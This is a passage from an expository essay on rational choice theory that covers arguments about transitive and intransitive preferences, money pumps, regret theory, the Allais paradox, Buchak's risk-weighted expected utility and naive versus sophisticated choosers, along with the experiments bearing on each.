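One defence of transitivity treats an intransitive preference as a mistake in logic. Anand answers that "A over B" and "B over C" contradict "C over A" only if we assume that a preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available. The economist Gordon Tullock's version of the defence relies on this assumption. He argued that if a person with circular preferences takes A when offered all three options, she cannot also prefer C to A. But she can prefer C when only A and C are offered, if the presence of B affects how she ranks them.

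Davidson offered a different defence, comparing preference with length. He argued that we could not measure length with numbers if "longer than" were not transitive, so we should interpret "longer than" in a way that makes it transitive, and do the same with "prefers". Anand replies by comparing preference with sport, where the top team may beat the second and the second may beat the third, while the third has the right players to beat the top team. As Veit reads him, Anand claims only that nobody has shown that preferences are more like lengths than like football results. A league with circular results needs some other rule to award the trophy, and Anand's comparison similarly leaves open how a person with circular preferences among three options is to choose when all three are available.

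Anand objected to the money pump argument on the grounds that people with intransitive preferences need not act on them in a series of trades. Anand (2009) returned to the subject in *The rationality of intransitive preference*, a handbook chapter whose subtitle refers to foundations for "the modern view". By then philosophers had designed money pumps for agents who foresee the whole series of trades.

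### A pump for agents who look ahead

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, showed that looking ahead does not always protect an agent with circular preferences from a money pump. One such pump repeats the offers that the agent refuses. But the agent must then predict what he would do at points he could reach only by making a mistake, and someone who has just made one mistake may well make another. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, a sequel to Rabinowicz's paper, describes a series of choices that avoids this difficulty. Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump also avoids it, with only three offers.

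The scholar again starts with A, and the dean announces everything in advance:

1. He can pay $20 to keep A, and the dean will make no more offers.
2. If he refuses, he can swap A for B at no charge.
3. If he refuses again, he can swap A for C at no charge.

If he refuses all three offers, he keeps A and pays nothing. But he knows that at offer 3 he would take C, because he prefers it to A. Refusing B at offer 2 would therefore leave him with C, and he prefers B to C, so he would take B. Refusing to pay at offer 1 would then leave him with B. He prefers A to B even when A costs $20, so he pays.

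Because paying ends the series, Gustafsson does not have to assume that the scholar trusts himself after a mistake. Suppose the scholar could reach offer 3 without making a mistake. He would take C there, so refusing B at offer 2 was a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. He can therefore reach offer 2 at most without a mistake. He would take B there, so refusing to pay at offer 1 is also a mistake. If his preferences stay the same as he gets a little richer or poorer, a longer series can cost him more than $1,000,000. A similar series works against circular preferences of any length.

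The scholar could save his $20 by refusing C at offer 3, although he prefers C to A and nothing else is now at stake. Anand's reply to the money pump works only if this refusal is rational. Gustafsson denies that it is, because he thinks a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit an agent who sticks to a plan in this way, but argues that rationality does not require such resolve. Anand's reply needs only the weaker claim that rationality allows it.

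A critic can also say that the scholar prefers C to A when those are the only two contracts, but may not once B has been on offer. Gustafsson answers with Broome's rule that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. He applies it to someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. She may reasonably dislike staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering, because it would make her a coward, so "staying at home" covers two different outcomes. The scholar has no such reason to care whether B was on offer, so under this rule a contract is the same outcome either way. The critic has to find a reason for him to care, and Gustafsson has to defend the rule.

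Even if the scholar does pay, that alone doesn't show that his preferences are irrational. Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent to act irrationally in even one possible situation, however unlikely, because being rational should not depend on luck. But Manski's farmer, who wants to do well with this field this year, might reasonably not care that a dean could exploit her. Rabinowicz also doubts that exploitability proves irrationality. He compares circular preferences with violations of Reflection, the principle that your present beliefs should agree with the beliefs you expect to have later. An exploiter can take advantage of those violations too.

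### Regret theory

Some theorists have gone further and proposed theories of rational choice in which preferences can be circular. The best known is regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982. An example involves three bets whose payments depend on which of three equally likely states occurs.

| State | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | $3 |
| 2 | $2 | $3 | $1 |
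| 3 | $3 | $1 | $2 |

Suppose a person compares two bets state by state and gives each difference a weight equal to its square. Bet A pays $1 less than bet B in states 1 and 2, and $2 more in state 3. The difference in A's favour has a weight of 4 and the two against it have a combined weight of 2, so she prefers A to B. She likewise prefers B to C, because B pays $2 more in state 2 and $1 less in the others. She also prefers C to A, because C pays $2 more in state 1 and $1 less in the others, so her preferences form a cycle.

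This circle depends on her giving disproportionate weight to large differences in payoff. If she weighted differences in proportion to their size, the three bets would tie. If she cared only about which bet was more likely to pay more, the circle would reverse, since B pays more than A in two of the three states. Anand's football example produces a circle through this last kind of comparison.

Loomes and Sugden began by observing that people compare what they get with what they would have got by choosing differently. Someone who took A regrets missing the extra dollar from B if she ends up in state 1. In state 3, she is glad to have avoided B, and a gap of $2 may affect her more than twice as much as a gap of $1. Loomes and Sugden argued that if people have these feelings and can foresee them, it is not irrational to take them into account.

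A drawback of regret theory is that its defender has to deny that the chances of the various sums determine how good a bet is. All three bets offer a one-third chance each of $1, $2 and $3, so for von Neumann and Morgenstern they are the same lottery and an agent must be indifferent between them.

The bettor also seems vulnerable to Gustafsson's pump. She would prefer A to B even if A paid 10 cents less in every state, because 1.90² is 3.61 and twice 1.10² is only 2.42. She would therefore pay 10 cents to keep A if she would otherwise end up with B. A regret theorist can reply that the squares apply to choices between two bets. When all three are on offer, a person who keeps A and ends up in state 1 has missed C's $3 as well as B's $2, so her regrets are different. This is a better defense than the scholar had, because the theory explains why the other options matter to her. But we can't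 predict what she will do in a series of trades until the theory specifies which missed bets she will regret.

Peter Fishburn's *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (1988) develops a more general theory, which replaces the utility of a single lottery with a function φ(p, q) that measures how strongly an agent prefers lottery p to lottery q. The agent prefers p when φ(p, q) is positive, and swapping the lotteries reverses the sign. The function is linear in each lottery, so we can calculate it by averaging over pairs of outcomes. Expected utility is the special case in which φ(p, q) is the expected utility of p minus that of q. In other cases φ(A, B), φ(B, C) and φ(C, A) can all be positive, so the agent's preferences form a cycle. An agent who has to choose among all three can still use the theory to decide. If the three preferences are equally strong, the agent likes an even chance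 of A, B or C exactly as much as each of them, since each beats one of the others and loses to one. The difficulty is that an agent who wins A in the draw would then rather have C.

### Baumann on when transitivity binds

The philosopher Peter Baumann thinks rationality requires some preferences to be transitive, but not others. In *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022), he describes Fred, who is choosing between a $2 slice of pizza, a $4 plate of spaghetti and a $6 veal saltimbocca. Fred doesn't mind paying $2 more for better food, but he does mind paying $4 more. Baumann assigns numbers to the differences between the meals.

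| Change of plan | Difference in taste | Difference in price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza to spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Spaghetti to saltimbocca | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca to pizza | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Every change is an improvement, so Fred's preferences are circular. The circle arises because he weighs two criteria, taste and price, and price is non-linear, so a price difference twice as large counts for much more than twice as much. Baumann holds that both features are common and reasonable, especially in important life decisions. If Fred cared only about taste, or if price differences counted in proportion to their size, his preferences would have to be transitive. Baumann also rules out any circle that contains both good and bad options, because it would commit someone to preferring a bad option to a good one.

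An obvious objection is that Fred fails to add the amounts together. He twice treats $2 as almost nothing, but then treats the same $4 as mattering a great deal. If he gave each meal its own score and compared the scores, his preferences would no longer be circular. Baumann replies that options have no scores of their own, because we can say how desirable something is only by comparing it with something else, and we can compare only two things at a time. It follows that Fred has no best lunch. Rationality does not determine which one he should choose, so he should simply pick one.

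Baumann first replies to the money pump that a rational person would stop trading once he saw what was going on. This works against the dean's original scheme but not against the Upfront Money Pump, in which the victim knows the whole scheme and pays because he knows it. Fred, holding the pizza, would pay a penny to keep it if refusing led to an offer of saltimbocca and then one of spaghetti. Baumann also objects that the argument assumes people can always avoid intransitive preferences, which is the point at issue. At worst, he says, Fred's irrationality is blameless and inevitable. That may excuse Fred, but Baumann thereby concedes that Fred's preferences are irrational in some sense, which is most of what Gustafsson wanted to prove.

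Baumann's other argument starts from a violation that people find easier to accept. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, so a person may be indifferent between any two cups that differ by a single grain. Yet she may strongly prefer an unsweetened cup to one with 10,000 grains. Suppose someone pays her a cent for each grain. She will always accept one more grain for one more cent, but she won't drink the last cup even for $100. The payments have turned her indifference between neighboring cups into a cycle of strict preferences.

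This shows that either both kinds of violation are acceptable or neither is, at least when a small payment is enough to break a tie. Baumann concludes that since intransitive indifference is acceptable, intransitive preference must be too. Gustafsson can draw the opposite conclusion, because an exploiter could add a few cents to turn intransitive indifference into a circle of preferences and then use it as a money pump. He has also suggested that the cups can be told apart indirectly. With one, two and three lumps, for instance, only the first tastes different from the third, so comparing each with the third reveals a difference between the first and the second.

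### Veit on rationality as a set of models

Veit thinks the dispute is confused, because there is no single true theory of rationality that could make transitivity correct or incorrect. He borrows a distinction from the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik. Psychologists and philosophers mostly ask whether someone reasons well, economists ask whether choices are consistent, and biologists ask whether behaviour maximises fitness, an animal's success in leaving descendants.

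These standards can conflict. In a model by Alasdair Houston and colleagues (2007), an animal must survive the winter by choosing among feeding sites that differ in the chance of finding food and the risk from predators. The strategy that maximises fitness leads to intransitive choices when the animal's energy reserves are moderate. Veit adds the case of Bob, who takes a steak on his first visit to a conference buffet, a salad on his second and sliced peaches on his third, although all three dishes are available every time. His choices look inconsistent if we ignore what he has already eaten.

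But Bob's case gives Anand little support, because a salad after a steak is not the same meal as a salad on an empty stomach, and Bob could rank three-course lunches transitively. Houston's animal can likewise rank whole strategies by fitness. Both examples show that we can misjudge an agent by looking at its choices one at a time.

Veit concludes that transitivity is an idealisation, and notes that even Anand thought it had "considerable pedagogical value". He suggests keeping it in a model where it helps and dropping it where it misleads. That is sensible advice for someone building a model, but it is less useful to Fred, who wants to know whether he has a reason to change his mind.

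### Do people have circular preferences?

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky tried to produce circular preferences in the laboratory. He used five gambles, each shown as a wheel with a winning sector, so that people could see the chances but not read them as numbers.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
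| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Neighbouring wheels look almost the same, so Tversky expected people to choose between them by the prize and prefer a to b, b to c, and so on. The difference in chances between a and e is plain, so he expected them to choose e over a. After a preliminary session with 18 students, he kept the eight who seemed most likely to behave this way and gave them each pair 20 times. Most of the eight showed the pattern. Because he selected them this way, we cannot infer from his results how common circular preferences are.

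People do not choose the same way every time, so Tversky needed a statistical version of the axiom. He used weak stochastic transitivity, under which someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, should choose A over C at least half the time. But a person can violate this condition without ever having a circular preference. Suppose she ranks the options A > B > C on a third of occasions, B > C > A on another third, and C > A > B on the rest. Each ranking is transitive, but over many choices she will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A.

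In 2011 the psychologist Michel Regenwetter and colleagues used this point to re-examine Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies. According to Veit, they argued that many of the supposed violations were consistent with transitive preferences. Regenwetter and Davis-Stober explain in *There Are Many Models of Transitive Preference* that transitivity is a rule of logic, whereas experimenters have only samples of choices, so any test needs a further theory about why choices vary. If a person's choices vary because they switch between transitive rankings, the percentages of the time they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A can't add up to more than 200, because no single ranking agrees with more than two of those preferences. Someone who made each choice 80% of the time would exceed that limit, but someone who made each choice 65% of the time would not.

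Later work has not settled whether people's preferences are intransitive. In *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications of Tversky's experiment and fitted a model to each person's choices separately. In the model, people compare gambles one dimension at a time, and their preferences may be transitive or not, depending on how much each difference counts. The model fitted most people very well, including many who violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way it predicted. This is better evidence for intransitive preferences than a count of violations, because the model explains how the violations arise, but a good fit does not by itself rule out that a person was switching between transitive rankings. Many of the transitive patterns also matched a simple rule of looking at one dimension and ignoring the rest. Someone who always takes the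 bigger prize, for example, is perfectly transitive but may have thought less about the gambles than someone whose choices go in a circle.

None of this can show that circular preferences are rational. Experiments can show whether people keep such preferences once they notice them, which is the test Savage proposed for his own axioms. When Tversky interviewed his students afterwards, none had realised that their choices were intransitive, and some denied it so firmly that they asked to see his records. They seem to have accepted transitivity as a standard while violating it. To support Anand, an experimenter would need to find people who recognise that their preferences are circular, understand what this could cost them, and still want to keep them.

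## Independence and attitudes to risk

Tversky's students violated transitivity, but they still seemed to think that preferences ought to be transitive. Independence is more disputed. It requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery. The best-known case against it is the pair of choices Allais published in 1953.

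### Allais's two choices

Allais described a choice between A and B and another between C and D. His prizes were in millions of francs, but many later writers use dollars.

| Option | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 10% | 0 | 90% |
| D | 0 | 11% | 89% |

Many people choose A and C. A guarantees them a million dollars, and they don't want to give that up for a gamble that could leave them with nothing. In the other choice they will probably win nothing whichever option they take, so they pick C for its larger prize, which is almost as likely as the smaller one.

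No utility function fits both preferences. Preferring A to B means that

u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.89u($1m) + 0.01u($0),

and subtracting 0.89u($1m) from both sides gives

0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0).

Preferring C to D means that

0.10u($5m) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($1m) + 0.89u($0),

and subtracting 0.89u($0) from both sides gives

0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1m).

The two results contradict each other, whatever the three utilities are. Someone who maximises expected utility can strictly prefer A and D, or B and C, but not A and C.

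To see how independence applies, let L be a lottery that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. We can then write all four options as mixtures.

| Option | With probability 0.11 | With probability 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | L | $1 million |
| C | L | Nothing |
| D | $1 million | Nothing |

Both choices compare a sure million with L, and in each choice the two options have the same right-hand column. Under independence that column makes no difference, so anyone who prefers A to B must prefer D to C. This argument assumes that a two-stage lottery is the same option as a single draw with the same odds. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, points out that people who choose A and C may be rejecting this assumption instead of independence, and that we cannot tell which from the usual experiments.

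Such examples do not require a certain option like A. The French engineer Morlat gave one without a sure thing at a conference in Paris in 1952. One option offers a 50% chance of 2,000 francs, a 49% chance of 1,000 francs and a 1% chance of the guillotine. The other raises the larger prize to a million francs, but also raises the chance of the guillotine to 2%. Morlat found that many reasonable people turned down the second option, but accepted it when the chance of the guillotine rose from 49% to 50% instead. The two choices differ only in a 48% chance that brings 1,000 francs in the first choice and the guillotine in the second, whichever option is taken.

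### Allais's rational man

Since the late 1970s, most decision theorists have treated Allais's example as experimental evidence that people do not maximise expected utility. But Mongin argues that Allais meant it as an argument about how a rational man would choose. At the Paris conference, hardly anyone defended expected-utility theory as a description of behaviour. The economist Paul Samuelson, one of its main supporters, called the theory "rather insignificant" for explaining what real people do and defended it as a norm. Allais therefore had little reason to collect evidence that people violate it.

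Allais thought that rationality under risk requires only that a person rank the options in order, use objective probabilities when they are available, and never choose a dominated option. These conditions do not imply independence. Supporters of expected utility could reply that Allais had merely picked a weaker definition of rationality, just as they had picked a stronger one. Allais meant his example to settle this disagreement by appealing to the judgement of people who are prudent and understand probability but still choose A and C.

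Mongin distinguishes two conclusions that Allais might have wanted. The weaker is that a rational person may sometimes depart from expected utility, and the stronger is that a rational person sometimes must. The attraction of a guaranteed million supports only the weaker conclusion, because rationality requires neither valuing certainty nor being indifferent to it. Mongin thinks that Allais would need, for the stronger conclusion, people who live by general rules they are prepared to defend, and whose rules allow only A and C. But the weaker conclusion is enough to show that rationality does not require independence.

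### Savage's tickets

Savage himself at first preferred A and C in Allais's problems, contrary to his own theory. He changed his mind after imagining the options as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. The table below is his, with the sums doubled to match those used above.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
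| C | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. Savage therefore looked only at the first eleven tickets, where A is identical to D and B is identical to C. He still preferred A to B, so he concluded that he should prefer D to C and that his original choice of C had been a mistake. In *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden describe this as "error-correcting" reasoning.

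But ignoring the tickets on which two options agree is what Savage's sure-thing principle requires, so the table cannot persuade someone who doubts that principle. Allais held that the parts of a lottery can complement one another, so we cannot judge them separately. In the choice between A and B, only ticket 1 could leave you with nothing. In the choice between C and D, 89 tickets already pay nothing under both options, and choosing C adds one more. Savage's table makes the structure of the choices clear but gives no reason to think that this difference is irrelevant.

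Another objection, raised by the economist Ole Hagen in 1972, is that Savage's argument depends on a convenient arrangement of the tickets. Allais specified only probabilities, so Savage had to choose which tickets would win. Suppose that C pays its $5 million on tickets 91 to 100 instead of 2 to 11. Its chances are the same, but if we ignore the tickets on which C and D agree, the choice no longer matches the one between A and B.

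Savage could answer that the numbers on the winning tickets should not matter. This answer relies on what *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) calls the reduction principle, that preferences between uncertain options should depend only on the probabilities of their outcomes. Suppose someone accepts Savage's argument, and so prefers D to C as he arranged the tickets, but prefers Hagen's version of C to D. If she is indifferent between the two versions of C, her preferences are not transitive. If she prefers Hagen's version, she cares about ticket numbers. Hagen's objection is therefore useful only to people willing to give up transitivity or the reduction principle, as regret theorists are. It is of little use to Allais, who thought a rational person should go by known probabilities.

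### Whether a rational agent may care about the minimum

Someone who maximises expected utility can still be cautious about money if, as Bernoulli assumed, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. But this caution cannot explain Allais's pattern. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $1 million has a utility of 1, an expected-utility maximiser prefers A to B only if $5 million has a utility below 1.1, and prefers C to D only if it has a utility above 1.1. Someone who chooses A and C is cautious about losing a guarantee but much less cautious when the odds are already poor, and no single set of utilities can represent both choices.

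In *Risk and Rationality*, Lara Buchak argues that rational agents choosing means to their ends may consider more than how good each outcome is. They may also take into account "global" properties of a lottery, such as its worst outcome or how widely its outcomes are spread. According to Ahmed in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, she objects to the "global neutrality" of Savage's theory, in which an improvement in one state of the world adds the same amount to an option's value whatever happens in the other states.

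A defender of independence can argue that only one ticket will come up. If it pays a million dollars, the money is worth no less because another ticket would have paid nothing. Appealing to the winner's relief or the loser's disappointment redescribes the outcomes, which raises the difficulties already discussed. Buchak claims that even someone with no such feelings may reasonably want a high minimum payoff.

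She has a good case, at least against the view that instrumental rationality alone requires independence. An agent's ends determine how good each outcome would be, but not obviously how far a chance of a very good outcome makes up for the risk of a bad one. Averaging is one way to make that trade-off, and it tends to produce the highest total over a long series of similar gambles, but Allais's subject, like Manski's farmer, may face the choice only once.

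### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. Suppose that a lottery's outcomes, from worst to best, are x₁ to xₙ, and that Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The value of the lottery is then

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The function r represents the agent's attitude to risk and rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, calls the formula a "worst-case-up recipe". We start with the utility of the worst outcome, which the agent is guaranteed at minimum, and add each possible improvement weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well.

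If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is smaller than p for all probabilities between 0 and 1, as with r(p) = p², possible improvements count for less and the agent avoids risk. With r(p) = √p, they count for more and the agent seeks risk (*Buchak on risk and rationality*, 2014).

Buchak applies the rule to Allais's choices with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million.

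| Option | Risk-weighted calculation | Risk-weighted score | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| C | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 | 0.11 |

The agent now prefers A to B and C to D. Choosing B instead of A reduces the chance of winning at least a million from 100% to 99%, which lowers the gamble's value by 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199. Choosing C instead of D reduces the same chance from 11% to 10%, which lowers the value by 0.0121 − 0.01 = 0.0021. In both cases, the 10% chance of getting $5 million instead of $1 million adds 0.01, which outweighs the smaller loss but not the larger one.

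With r(p) = p², the agent makes Allais's choices for a range of utilities, whenever the gain in utility from nothing to $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99 times the gain from nothing to $1 million. The rule also keeps much of the standard theory. Because it gives every lottery a number, the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. As long as r always rises with p, the agent also never prefers a lottery with a worse chance of reaching every level of utility.

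### Objections to Buchak's theory

Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg think that r(p) = p², the function Buchak uses as an illustration, makes agents implausibly cautious. If utility is proportional to money, an agent with this function turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299. This is a problem for the illustration more than for her theory. With r(p) = p^1.5, for instance, the agent would accept the bet once the prize reached about $183, and would still make Allais's choices if $5 million were worth between 1.15 and 1.47 times as much as $1 million.

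A more serious difficulty arises when we simplify a decision. With r(p) = p², a lottery with equal chances of utilities 0, 1 and 2 is worth (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. If we replace the two worse outcomes with a single outcome of utility 1/4, the value of an even chance of 0 or 1, the lottery's value falls to 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9, although we have only summarised part of it. In expected-utility theory, this kind of summary never changes the value. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, refers to an example of this contrast from a 2015 paper by Briggs on the costs of abandoning the sure-thing principle. An agent who follows Buchak's rule therefore has to describe its options in full before evaluating them. Buchak considers this an advantage, because the theory is sensitive to the outcomes the agent ultimately cares about.

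Thoma and Weisberg use this feature against her account of Allais's choices. A million dollars is not valuable for its own sake. People who win it can still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit, and people who win nothing can still have good lives. To represent these risks, they replace each prize with a bell curve of possible utilities, centred on 0, 1 or 2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Under r(p) = p², A now scores about 0.887 and B about 0.900. The agent therefore prefers B to A and still prefers C to D, as it would if it maximised expected utility.

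The agent changes its mind because A is no longer certain to turn out well. Anyone who chooses A already faces the risks of an ordinary life, so B's extra 1% chance of winning nothing doesn't take away a guarantee. Making the agent more cautious doesn't by itself restore Allais's pattern, because as the exponent in r rises, the agent comes to prefer D to C before it comes to prefer A to B. The pattern does return if the standard deviation is 0.1 and the exponent is between 2.05 and about 2.9, but the agent must then be almost completely certain that life with the million would turn out better than life without it.

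Buchak replies that the curves should be skewed rather than bell-shaped. A million dollars opens up many possibilities but makes the worst ones much less likely, so its curve should have a long tail only on the bad side. The curve for winning nothing should have a long tail on the good side. She also thinks $5 million is worth less than twice as much as $1 million to most people. If it is worth 1.3 times as much, her skewed curves produce Allais's pattern under r(p) = p² with a spread of up to 0.17. The curves also overlap more plausibly, with a 0.3% chance that winning nothing leads to a utility above 0.5. She admits that this is speculative, since nobody knows how people who choose A and C think about the money.

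Buchak's other reply is that people should take a thought experiment as it is described. Someone who answers a question about a runaway trolley by offering to jump onto the tracks has not accepted its terms. Likewise, Allais's subjects should treat the sums as stand-ins for things that are good in themselves. This reply defends the case against independence, which needs only one reasonable violation, even an artificial one. It is a weaker defense of risk-weighted utility as a guide to life, where almost every outcome is a further gamble. Thoma and Weisberg note that Buchak expects her rule and the standard one to recommend much the same choices once an agent has described its options in full.

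The philosopher James Joyce attributes Allais's pattern to two irrational tendencies. People give losses more weight than equal gains, and the way a choice is described affects what they count as a loss. Someone offered a guaranteed million may think of it as already theirs and so see B as risking a loss, whereas C and D offer only gains. Buchak agrees that these tendencies are irrational and could lead people to choose A and C. But she argues that some people choose this way because they care more about how things go in the worse cases, and her theory represents this concern.

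Buchak cites an experiment by Adam Oliver (2003) that used health outcomes instead of money. Of 38 people, 14 made Allais's choices, and seven of those explained both choices. Two gave reasons like Buchak's, two gave reasons like Joyce's, and three gave a mixture. Seven people are far too few to show which explanation is more common, but Buchak needs only some people to have reasons like hers.

Armendt questions whether an attitude to risk has to be "global" rather than "regional". Someone might be cautious about her health but bold with her savings, and would then need more than one risk function. Buchak's formula does not determine which one applies to a decision that affects both, such as whether to pay for an operation.

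### How common the violations are

Allais sent out a questionnaire in 1952 and found violations of independence in 46% of about 100 replies. In the best-known later experiment, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) offered up to 72 people a choice between 2,400 in Israeli currency for certain and a lottery that paid 2,500 with probability 0.33, 2,400 with probability 0.66 and nothing with probability 0.01. Of these people, 82% chose the sure payment. Kahneman and Tversky then removed a 0.66 chance of 2,400 from both options, leaving a choice between a 0.34 chance of 2,400 and a 0.33 chance of 2,500. This time, 83% chose the chance of 2,500. At least 61% made both choices and so violated independence.

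As Mongin notes, Kahneman and Tversky had picked their numbers skilfully. Violation rates in other experiments of the period were mostly between 27% and 42%. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) conclude that the effect is fragile and depends on the sums and probabilities the experimenter uses. But random mistakes do not easily explain it, because most of the people who violated independence in the early experiments chose A and C rather than B and D.

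Allais also devised a version in which the experimenter reduces all the chances of winning in the same proportion. For example, someone might prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, so switching violates independence. Experimenters find clearly higher rates of violation in this version. When Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson tested 19 people in 1979, 12 made choices clearly inconsistent with independence in problems of this type, and only three were entirely consistent.

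### Whether people accept independence when they understand it

These results are weak evidence about whether rationality requires independence, because people can regret their choices, as Savage did. In 1968 MacCrimmon gave business executives two written arguments, one for Savage's position and one for Allais's, and asked which was more logical. According to Buchak, about 40% made Allais's choices, and 80% picked Allais's argument in one version of the experiment and 50% in another. Many moved towards independence when MacCrimmon interviewed them afterwards, but he may have talked them into it.

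In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky ran a study without an interview. They showed people who had obeyed the independence axiom an argument for Allais's choices, and people who had violated it an argument for Savage's. Everyone then chose again, and 17 of the 29 people chose as Allais would. Another group rated both arguments before choosing. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but then mostly chose in line with expected utility.

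Experimenters at the University of Osnabrück repeated the earlier test with 147 people who could win real money. Of the 60 people who had violated the sure-thing principle, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 31 switched to Allais's pattern after reading the argument for it. The overall rate of violation stayed at about 41%, but the violations became much less random. At first they were split about equally between the two directions, but afterwards 50 people made Allais's choices and only 11 made the opposite ones. Some people may have switched to please the experimenters, but that would not explain why the two arguments persuaded different proportions of their readers.

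Defenders of the axiom can cite *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), in which Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, had them choose between lotteries, and then showed them any conflicts between the two. The sure-thing principle appealed to 83%, but three-quarters of these people then violated it. When shown the conflict, 34% of the violators changed their choices and 16% gave up the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered control rules with no particular appeal, and 64.5% of participants selected none of them, so people were not simply agreeing to every rule.

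Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. This is good evidence that the sure-thing principle is attractive when people consider it in general terms. But only about a third of the people who broke a rule they had endorsed changed their choices to fit it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes a modified version of the experiment, in which about 25% of participants violated an axiom in a way that had a clear interpretation. Nearly 70% of these violations were intentional. These figures cover several axioms, including transitivity, so we cannot tell how many of the intentional violations concerned independence.

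The experiments favour Allais's weaker conclusion. If violating independence were simply a mistake, a clear explanation should make most people stop, as it did Savage. Instead, a substantial minority keep or even adopt Allais's choices after reading the arguments against them. They could all be wrong, since the popularity of a choice doesn't make it rational. But defenders of independence have often relied on its intuitive appeal, and Allais's choices appeal to many people too.

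## Independence when choices come in sequence

Many people keep Allais's choices after reading the arguments against them, so defenders of independence need more than the axiom's intuitive appeal. Their strongest practical argument is that someone who violates independence may settle on a plan and then, when the time comes to carry it out, want to do something else, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

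Machina, in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, explains independence with a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, you get some fixed lottery. Before the toss, you must say which of two other lotteries you want if it lands heads. Your answer matters only if the coin lands heads, so it seems you should pick the lottery you would pick without the coin. This reasoning assumes that a choice made before the toss should match one made after it. An agent is dynamically consistent if its preferences among plans agree with the preferences it will have when it acts on them.

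### Allais's first choice in two stages

Suppose a player draws one of 100 numbered tickets. If she draws one of tickets 12 to 100, which has probability 0.89, she wins $1 million at once. Otherwise, she then chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble L, which pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. Planning to take the million gives her Allais's option A, and planning to gamble gives her option B.

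The player follows Buchak's risk-weighted rule, with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, as before. At the choice point, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65.

| When she compares them | Taking the million | Taking the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Before drawing a ticket | 1 | 0.9901 |
| At the choice point | 1 | 1.65 |

She therefore plans to take the million, but will want the gamble if she gets the chance. If she knows this about herself, the game is worth only 0.9901 to her at the start. If her utility is proportional to money up to $1 million, she would pay any sum below $9,900 to have the gamble removed before she draws. After paying $9,000, for example, she is certain to finish with $991,000, worth 0.991. Yet she could have had the full million for certain by turning the gamble down.

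A player who prefers the million at the choice point faces the same conflict with Allais's other pair, in which tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing. She plans to gamble because she prefers C to D, but at the choice point she prefers the million. Someone who makes Allais's choices can avoid a conflict between her plan and her later preference in both games only if she is indifferent between the million and L.

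### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

A naive chooser picks the plan she likes best without asking whether she will stick to it. In the first game, she intends to take the million, but if she draws one of the first eleven tickets, she changes her mind and gambles. She ends up with B, which she had thought worse than A. She would not pay to have the gamble removed, because she doesn't expect to take it.

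A sophisticated chooser predicts what she would do at the choice point and works backwards. She knows that she would gamble, so she pays the $9,000. If nobody offers to remove the gamble, she gets B, as the naive chooser does, but she expects to.

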